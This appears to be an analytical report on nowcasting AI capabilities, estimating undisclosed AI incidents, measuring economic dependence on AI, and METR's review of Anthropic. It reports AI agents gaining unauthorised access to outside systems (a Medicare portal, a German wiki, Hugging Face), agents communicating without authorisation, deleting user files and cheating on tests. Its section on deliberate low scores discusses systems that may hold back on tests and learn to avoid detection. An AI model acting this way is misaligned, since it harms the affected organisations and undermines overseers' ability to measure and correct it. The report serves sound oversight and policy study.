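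Public scores can lag behind the best systems on checkable tasks and still exaggerate what those systems do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. Converting ECI scores into METR's units gave the best system on 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's internal figure was 133 times smaller, at about 12 minutes, and Google's was 177 times smaller, at about 9 minutes. When the comparison used the same models rather than the best ones, the ratios were 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

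Part of this gap probably comes from how people measure the work. METR times people who are new to a project. An experienced employee would finish the same job faster, so the company would count it as a shorter task. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. The conversion from ECI scores is also uncertain, because METR's older suite had so few long tasks. But errors would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33, and METR says that AI systems do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

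A nowcast of AI capability therefore has to specify the kind of work it covers. Multiplying a coding score by 2.2 to correct for a four-month delay may give a good estimate of the best system's coding score today, but that estimate is weak evidence of whether the system could run a research project.

### When a low score is deliberate

Elicitation can fail because testers choose the wrong tools or allow too little computing time, or because the system does not try. According to METR's progress report, AI systems in early 2026 could typically tell when they were being tested and behaved better in tests. METR also warned that capable systems may hold back on tests of ability. In June it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

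This evidence is stronger for awareness than for deliberate underperformance. METR has improved its automated monitors for cheating and underperformance, but any cases they miss still go uncounted. If every generation of systems hid half of its horizon, the chart would show the correct growth rate but half the correct level. If only the newest generation did so, progress would appear to stop for about 3.6 months. Estimates based on past delays would not reveal either problem.

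Better behaviour is also hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse problems. If a future system shows far fewer problems, it may be safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR argued that testers can't settle this with an ordinary evaluation before release, since they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. It has also considered building highly realistic simulations and looking for signs of test awareness in a system's internal activity, though it was unsure whether the simulations could be made realistic enough.

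### What a capability nowcast would need

To estimate today's best system from public scores, forecasters would need to know how long earlier scores took to appear. Developers could help by recording when each version finished training, when staff began to use it and how it scored at each stage, even if they published the records later. With enough of these records, an analyst could build a version of the reporting triangle, with a row for each system and a column for each month since training, including the early months that the public mostly doesn't see now.

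Analysts would also need to store each version of the published horizons, because the estimates get revised. METR lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12 within two weeks, when it corrected its fitting method. It lowered its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from nine minutes to four when it introduced a new set of tasks. METR helps by dating its updates and publishing its data and code. Without such records, someone looking back could mistake the effect of a new method for a change in the systems, or assume forecasters had figures that did not yet exist.

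Test designers need to have harder tasks ready before systems can solve the old ones. If the best horizon is 16 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks of full-time work, in two years. In the time a person would take to attempt one such task, the horizon would double twice. Test designers would therefore have to rely on expert estimates of task length, or stop using human time as a unit and estimate difficulty from AI systems' results alone.

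Finally, testers would need to retest old systems with better scaffolds. Suppose they find that horizons are typically 25% longer six months after the first score, and another 20% longer six months after that. As in the chain-ladder method, these gains multiply. Testers would then expect a new system that first scores 20 hours to reach 20 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 30 hours within a year, with no change to the system itself. They would have to develop the new scaffolds on separate practice tasks, or they would overestimate the gains. The correction would also fail for a new system that held back in ways the old ones did not.

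Re-testing old systems also lets evaluators compare results from old and new test suites. METR did not run the oldest systems it had tested on the enlarged suite it introduced in January 2026, so it could not directly compare growth rates between the two suites over the whole period since 2019. Evaluators can re-test old systems only while developers keep them available.

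## How many AI incidents have happened but are not yet disclosed?

Harm caused by AI systems also becomes public late. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the government 30 days after that (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). The public heard about it in late September.

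An AI incident has three dates: when it occurred, when the developer detected it and when somebody made it public. With these dates for enough incidents, an analyst could build a reporting triangle, as epidemiologists do to account for late case reports, and estimate how many incidents have happened but not yet been disclosed.

### From occurrence to disclosure

| Incident | Occurred | Detected by the developer | Made public | Occurrence to disclosure |
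|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of six OpenAI incidents | October 2025 | Mid-March 2026 or later | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | 9 September | About 8 months |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| German wiki, OpenAI | May to June 2026 | Weeks before disclosure | 4 September, confirmed on the 5th | 2 to 4 months |
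| Medicare portal, OpenAI | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | Late September | About 14 weeks |
| New South Wales website, OpenAI | June 2026 | 29 September | 2 October | 3 to 4 months |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI | 10 to 13 July 2026 | 19 to 20 July | 16 July, cause on the 21st | 6 days, cause 11 days |

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, became public fastest because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face published a notice three days before OpenAI's security alert. The delay still depends on what counts as the event. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first sign of unauthorised communication between the agents to 12 May, 70 days before the company's disclosure. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the activity was. The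 date of detection could therefore be late May or 20 July.

Outside researchers published the wiki case first. They reported it on a Friday and OpenAI acknowledged it the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Benton writes in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that OpenAI had known for weeks.

One of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September happened in October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the previous six months. If both accounts are right, OpenAI did not notice the October case for at least four and a half months.

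A warning can also be delayed after the developer sends it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Medicare case from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

### Searching stored logs

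On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Within a day the company found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic had not noticed any of them when they happened, and neither had the two affected organisations it managed to reach.

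This resembles re-testing stored blood samples. If a laboratory tests January's samples with a method it developed in July, any infection it finds counts as a January infection. The laboratory also learns how many of January's infections doctors missed at the time, which it couldn't learn from new case reports.

The first search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the much larger search that followed. A first filter selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search recovered all four incidents and found no others of similar severity.

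Anthropic had therefore noticed none of the four at the time. If it normally noticed half of such incidents, it would miss all four only about 6% of the time, so its detection rate was probably lower. But all four occurred in tests built by the same partner and had a similar cause, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated cases would be.

The larger search is reassuring about undiscovered incidents of this kind at Anthropic, but it doesn't rule them out. A search that catches only 80% of incidents would still find all four known ones 41% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the search. The filter was also not designed to find incidents without internet access. When Anthropic tested a newer monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, it caught all the incidents except the one that worried the company most. If serious incidents are generally harder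 to recognise, estimates based on the known cases will understate how serious the hidden ones are.

BTW Media warns against dividing three incidents by 141,006 runs to get a failure rate. The runs differed in model, test and opportunity to cause harm, and four of the six affected runs reached the same organisation.

OpenAI's search is larger and was still under way in October. Kitson's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (2026) reports that it covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the New South Wales case on 29 September and told the state government after a 48-hour review, so almost all of the delay came before detection.

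凤凰网's *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working back through its records month by month and has warned that it may contact more organisations. A backwards search can leave the oldest months the least complete, rather than the most recent ones as reporting delays do in an epidemic, so a low count for early 2026 might only mean that nobody had searched those months yet.

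### What developers have to report

The main reporting duties apply to developers of the most capable models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the European and Californian rules, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the American deadlines.

| Rule | Deadline | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment |
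| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Mostly physical harm, or a catastrophe with 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same as California's |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | 6 business days if ready to disclose, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex cases | Suspected misalignment that OpenAI's reviewers decide to disclose |

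The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the EU list, but the guidelines aren't binding. A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines that depend on severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

These thresholds left out the best-known cases of 2026. California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts without physical harm, but only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI thinks a developer can't judge that with confidence. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the thresholds in the state laws.

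OpenAI reported the Hugging Face case to the EU's AI Office, which considered the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report it, because "property" in the EU definition seems to mean physical objects, and the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had never put on the European market. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the wiki case does not fit neatly into the code's categories of security breach and serious harm. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report another case, which affected the software registry RubyGems in May.

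*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI firms themselves. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Most of the incidents in the first table would then be much more likely to qualify for mandatory reporting.

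Wider thresholds would not shorten the time before detection. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. If it had covered the Medicare case, it could have cut the 30 days between discovery and notification to 15, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. It would have changed little in New South Wales, where OpenAI told the state within days. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. LawAI therefore proposes a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures, and GovAI suggests testing legal protection for developers that report early and candidly.

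OpenAI's voluntary targets have a different gap, because complex cases that involve third parties generally go on a slower track. Cases like Medicare and Hugging Face would probably not get the 6-day or 12-day target. Fischer and Presta give the example of Google, which took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

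### Trying a nowcast

At the end of August 2026, the public did not know that OpenAI's agents had entered any Australian government website in June. By 2 October, OpenAI had notified six Australian government sites of agent activity, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) dates the unauthorised access to June.

Suppose an analyst had tried to nowcast the June total at the end of August, with no incidents yet reported (C = 0). baselinenowcast's formula, (C + 1 − F)/F, gives 1 if half of June's incidents should have come out by then (F = 0.5), and 9 if only a tenth should have (F = 0.1). The true total, which is at least several, lies between these estimates. With no reports, the estimate depends entirely on the assumed delay, and the analyst had no basis for choosing one.

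That delay has also changed abruptly, because one disclosure prompts others. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) lists disclosures by Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute between 16 July and 4 August. Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

Suppose an undisclosed incident normally has a 5% chance of coming out each month, but a 40% chance while developers are searching old logs after a scandal. In normal times, 14% of incidents would come out within three months, compared with 78% during the searches. If ten incidents from one month have come out after three months, the estimated total for that month is about 70 at the normal rate and about 13 at the higher rate. Ten incidents are too few to determine which rate applies, especially if several share a cause and came out in the same announcement.

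The count also depends on the definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI "incident" is, and includes both events that caused harm and near misses. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies the loss of files as an incident because it harmed users. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, whether or not they caused harm. Combining these lists would count some events twice and mix serious breaches with cheating on tests.

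Incidents that nobody detects never enter the triangle. METR, which relied mostly on public reports, could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or kept to themselves. A nowcast of all undisclosed AI incidents is therefore not possible with the 2026 data. It is more realistic to estimate the number for one developer and one kind of incident, where a search has covered most of the records. The evidence suggests that Anthropic's stored test runs contain few or no further cases of serious unauthorised access up to the time of the second search. OpenAI's unfinished review does not support the same conclusion, and neither company's records provide evidence about other developers.

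### Dates, definitions and audits

The easiest improvement would be for regulators to publish the dates on which each incident occurred, was detected and was disclosed, which they could do without revealing technical details. Californian reports must already include the date of the incident, but the public sees only a yearly aggregate. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, already lists the Medicare case under 18 June, the day it occurred. Regulators would also need to keep old versions of their lists, so that analysts could later measure how quickly each month's count grew as late reports arrived.

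A common definition of an incident should rest on events that an outsider can verify. LawAI proposes that developers report any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if nobody is harmed. Including such near misses would raise the count immediately, just as opening more test sites raises the number of confirmed infections. Regulators could avoid mistaking this increase for a rise in incidents by counting near misses separately.

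Random audits of logs would help count incidents that nobody has noticed, and they work well for common problems. If 1% of transcripts contain some minor misconduct, an auditor who reads 3,000 random transcripts will find about 30 cases, and the estimated rate will typically be within a fifth of the true one. Developers would have to keep logs long enough to be audited, and GovAI wants rules on which data they must preserve.

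Simple random sampling is too weak to detect rare, serious incidents reliably. Anthropic's first filter set aside about 472 million transcripts. If an auditor read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing, incidents could still be present in up to 0.1% of them, or about 470,000 transcripts. Auditors would do better to sample heavily from the riskiest runs, such as security tests with internet access.

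They could also plant records of known or invented incidents in the logs and see how many the developer's search catches. If it catches 80 of 100 planted records and finds four real incidents, the best estimate of the true number is five. This estimate holds only if the planted records are as hard to recognise as the real ones.

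## How can dependence on AI be measured before AI is withdrawn?

Dependence on AI is the loss that would follow if AI were withdrawn. Large withdrawals have been rare, so this loss is harder to observe than a running system's behavior, which testers can measure, or past incidents, which developers can search for in their logs. Most published figures instead measure adoption, meaning how many people and firms use AI and how much they use it.

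### Two insurers with equal usage

Suppose two insurers, Alder and Birch, each settle 1,000 claims a day and use AI for 800 of them. Alder has kept its experienced claims staff, who check the AI's decisions and practise settling claims by hand. Birch has dismissed most of its claims staff and thrown away its old procedures. Both pay the same provider the same amount, so neither a survey nor a payment record would distinguish them.

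If AI became unavailable, Alder would settle 700 claims on the first day and be back to 1,000 after 10 days. Birch would settle 200 and need 100 days to hire and train people. If recovery is steady, the total loss is:

claims lost = ½ × first day's shortfall × days to recover

Alder would lose 1,500 claims and Birch 40,000, about 27 times as many. In a one-day outage, Alder would lose 300 and Birch 800, less than three times as many. Most of the difference comes from how long each firm takes to recover, which a short outage doesn't show.

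### Why adoption figures disagree

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% did in the period ending 3 May 2026, and Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *The AI Divide In Businesses* reports 21.7% for July.

Other measures are two to four times as high. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a population survey in which about 41% of people used generative AI for work. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey of senior executives by three central banks and an Australian university. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts how many of its customers pay for AI, and TechInformed reports Ramp's latest figure.

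| Measure | Whom it covers | What counts as use | Latest US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | Sample of about 1.2 million businesses | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 21.7%, July 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Using generative AI for work | About 41%, November 2025 |
| Executive survey | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries | Any current use by the business | 78%, November 2025 to January 2026 |
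| Ramp's AI Index | More than 70,000 businesses, all Ramp customers | Paying for AI models, platforms or tools | 56%, July 2026 |

Part of the disagreement comes from counting firms rather than workers. If one firm with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each do not, only 10% of firms use AI, but they employ 92% of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses the Census survey for November 2025 to January 2026, puts adoption at 18% of firms but 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting by employment closes more than half of the gap between the firm survey and the population survey. Some of the rest may be people who use AI at work without the person who answers the survey for their firm knowing.

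Survey wording also affects measured AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that the official figure had stayed between 3% and 9% for two and a half years. It soon rose to around 18% under a new question covering any business function, mostly because of the change in wording rather than new users.

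The Census survey is the best basis for a national estimate because the Bureau chooses whom to ask, although only about 10% of businesses responded during one AI supplement, according to National Academies slides. Ramp's data show real payments and don't depend on anyone's memory, but they cover only firms that chose Ramp. As with the Facebook survey of vaccinations, having many records doesn't correct for that. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also publish data on the use of their own services, but the data cover only each company's customers and can't show what those customers would do if the service ended.

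More detailed adoption data still don't measure dependence. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. Ramp found that the median adopter spends $12 per employee a month on AI, while the top 1% spend $7,401. In *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, Ramp announces a shift from counting adopters to tracking spending per employee, because the share of businesses using AI is approaching 100%. But a firm that pays for one cheap tool may have no other way to run its payroll, and so may depend on AI more than a heavy spender with a second supplier and a full staff.

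A more useful clue is that respondents to the executive survey reported that AI had so far had little effect on employment or productivity. If so, most of the people who did the work before AI were probably still employed at the start of 2026, and the average firm would have lost little output without AI, although firms like Birch could have lost more.

Economists also estimate consumer surplus, the value that users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts this at $172 billion a year for generative AI in the United States. This estimate comes closer to measuring dependence than a count of users, but it leaves out how long users would need to adjust to losing AI and the effects on anyone who relies on their work.

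### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

The best-studied withdrawal began on 31 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered a ban on ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI restored access on 28 April. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers in Italy with similar ones in France and Portugal, using the public activity of 88,022 people on the code-sharing site GitHub.

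During the ban, Italian programmers' output of code and new projects fell by 6.4% relative to the others, then returned to normal. The quarter who had joined GitHub most recently produced 15.2% less. Four weeks after access returned, they were still about 8.5% below their earlier level, although the evidence for this figure is weak. More experienced programmers showed no significant change.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied the same ban and found almost the opposite. It followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and three other countries over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they resolved slightly fewer routine issues. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two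 working days after the ban. An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered about 8,000 professional users and reported that output fell by around 50% on those two days before recovering.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short window. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a 7.9% fall in the first week alone. The studies also used different comparison countries and different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a person did anything on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions. If someone went from making ten changes a day to two, only the second measure would show the drop.

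The researchers disagree about which substitutes people had during Italy's ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky list the chatbots Claude and Bard as still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say neither had launched in Europe. GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code, remained available throughout. Output fell by 5.2% on projects in programming languages that Copilot supported and by 8.5% on the others. Some people may have switched to Copilot, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found tentative signs that Italians used private networks to get around the ban, which would make any measured loss too small.

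Italy's ban on ChatGPT also affected people who had never used it, and a survey of AI users would miss their losses. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, so investors paid more to trade.

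All these results concern much weaker AI systems than today's. METR's time horizons for leading systems grew from minutes in 2023 to hours by early 2026, so the effects of losing a chatbot that helps with short pieces of code are a poor guide to the effects of losing a system that can complete a day's work.

### Outages lasting a few hours

Service failures offer newer and more frequent evidence. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 providers of AI and related services since January 2025. It includes 709 disruptions to programming tools that lasted between one hour and a day. These disruptions averaged under four hours, but there were so many that at least one developer's tools were down about 14% of the time.

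Wu used these outages to study people who run automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain, where new programs and trades are public. When OpenAI's or Anthropic's services failed for eight hours, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level that day. It was 66% two days later and 123% the day after that, although the rebound could be chance. The total over the four days was about 15% below usual. Programs already running traded as usual.

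These traders have to keep rewriting their programs as the markets change, so an AI outage of several months would probably reduce their trading as the old programs became outdated. Anyone who looked only at their current trading would miss this dependence.

Some investors react to ChatGPT outages within minutes. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that stock trading volume fell significantly during outages. Xiaoxue He estimated in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* that individual investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%. These falls show that investors were using ChatGPT, but they do not measure what investors lost, since someone who postpones a trade until the afternoon may lose nothing.

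Heavy use can also leave people less dependent. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant went down, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Fable 5 returned for all customers and Mythos 5 for approved American organisations, as AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports.

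This was a weak test of dependence. Anthropic had widely released Fable 5 only that week, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), so customers had no time to reorganise their work around it. All of Anthropic's other models also stayed available. AP's reports cover the order and the dispute over it but give no figures for lost work.

The episode is more informative about substitutes. In late June, while both models were still offline, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the government. A firm that had planned to replace one company's best model with another's could have found both unavailable. Older models were still available, and many firms seem content with models that aren't the best. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes companies that set cheaper models as the default for all staff because they perform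 well enough. Such firms could probably manage without any particular frontier model, but that doesn't show they could manage without AI.

### Why short outages mislead

During a short outage, managers have no reason to hire or retrain anyone, because they expect the service to return. People can postpone work, use another provider or finish tasks that don't need AI, but none of these options would help for long if every provider were unavailable for a year.

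An outage also tests only the staff a firm has that day. Suppose a fifth of the employees who can work without AI leave each year, and their replacements never learn how. After three years, only about half of the original group remain. A firm that coped well with an outage in the first year might cope badly with the same outage in the fourth, even if its use of AI hasn't changed.

Short outages can also exaggerate the loss. Switching providers or finding old instructions takes time, so the first hours may be the worst. If Alder lost AI for a year, it would fall short by 300 claims on the first day but by an average of only about six a day over the year. A firm that adapts quickly loses less per day in a long withdrawal than in a short one, but the daily loss may stay high for months if a firm has no trained people.

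### Do people lose the skill?

A Polish study of colonoscopies is the most cited evidence that people become dependent on AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined four centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth. In procedures done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% before the centres adopted AI to 22.4% afterwards. According to The Decoder, the sample was 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors.

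If about half of those procedures came before the change, chance would typically move the difference by 2.3 percentage points, so a fall of 6 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone. After the centres introduced AI, they randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without it, but the study compares the unaided ones with procedures from an earlier period. That comparison was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the rate.

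Two further results complicate the interpretation. Awesome Capital's *Relying on AI in Colonoscopies May Erode Clinicians' Skills* (2025) notes that detection with AI was not significantly higher than before AI was introduced. Perhaps the doctors had lost skill and AI made up for it, or growths had become harder to find for some other reason, which would lower detection both with and without AI. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. It could also be regression to the mean, since a centre with an unusually high rate at first will tend to have a more ordinary one later.

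Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, blamed the fall partly on over-reliance on AI, according to Rogelberg (2025). The form of over-reliance matters because two doctors could have the same detection rate on their first day without AI but recover at different speeds. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the highlight on the screen might recover within days, while one who has forgotten what a flat growth looks like might need months of training.

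The evidence on programmers is mixed. Bonabi and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which students who worked with a language model improved their coding skills but gained little in finding and correcting errors. During the Italian ban, programmers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though this result was only weakly statistically significant. Bonabi and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT helps people learn, in contrast to earlier warnings about superficial understanding. However, they counted a language as learned when it appeared in a person's projects. Someone who can write in a language only with ChatGPT's help would count as having learned it, so the fall during the ban may partly measure dependence instead of skill.

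A better trial would give AI to a randomly chosen group of programmers for several months, then test everyone without it. Since people can gain one skill while losing another, the test would have to cover finding errors as well as writing code.

### Measuring dependence with switch-off exercises

A firm can estimate its dependence on AI by withdrawing AI tools from randomly chosen teams and comparing their output and errors with those of the other teams. It would also have to count the work that piles up, because teams that know when AI will return may leave difficult cases until then. In Wu's data, the delayed programs seem to have appeared about three days after an outage, so a test lasting one or two days would mostly measure postponement.

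Even a ten-day exercise may be too short to estimate recovery time. Suppose Birch's shortfall is 800 claims a day at the start and 720 ten days later. If the shortfall continues to shrink by 80 claims a day every ten days, Birch recovers after 100 days and loses 40,000 claims in total. If it instead shrinks by 10% every ten days, Birch loses about 76,000 claims in total. Both patterns fit the results equally well. To tell which is right, Birch would need a longer exercise or separate evidence, such as how long it takes to train a new claims handler.

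The firm should also run the exercise with and without substitutes. Suppose another provider could take over 600 of the 800 claims that AI handles each day. If the main provider failed, Alder would lose nothing, and Birch would at first lose 200 claims a day instead of 800. If both providers failed together, the second contract would not help. Few companies explain their outages, but of the disruptions to programmers' tools for which a cause was stated, Wu attributes 27% to a failure at an outside cloud service. Two AI providers that rent computers from the same cloud company may therefore fail together.

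Firms can leave AI switched on and still estimate how many people can do the work without it. Suppose an insurer has 200 claims handlers and asks 40 of them, chosen at random, to settle a standard claim unaided. If 22 succeed, about 110 of the 200 can probably do it, whereas counting job titles would give 200. The estimate of 110 will typically be off by about 14 because of chance.

Switching off medical AI could harm patients if AI does find more disease. But experts who commented on the Polish study recommended regular practice without AI, and the results would also serve as measurements. A hospital would need about 820 unaided procedures from before it adopted AI and another 820 from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the Polish study. A hospital that already uses AI for every procedure can no longer collect the earlier set.

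Adding up the results of individual firms would understate the loss from a general withdrawal. If ten insurers each plan to rehire from the same 300 retired claims handlers, each could pass its own exercise, but they could not all carry out their plans at once. Unless a regulator can require firms to take part, relying on volunteers would bias the total further, because firms like Birch have the most reason to refuse. An economy-wide estimate would therefore need a random sample of firms and some exercises in which a whole industry or region draws on the same pool of people.

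## What would a bank-style examination of AI developers require?

Bank supervisors can inspect records that depositors and investors never see, and they can order a weak bank to raise capital. Nobody has both comparable access to AI developers and comparable authority over them. The nearest case is METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic in 2026, for which the company shared some of its internal records.

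### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

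Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
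| Other defensible analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The 95% interval covers only the error in each model's score. Different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

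Scores for public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this explanation fails once unreleased internal models are included, and that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR could place these models on the timeline because it knew when most Anthropic employees had gained access to each one. Those access dates are the closest thing to event dates that any outsider has had for new AI capabilities.

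METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current increase, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

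### The public statement and the private one

Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

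The public got one warning, when Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in the statement because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate.

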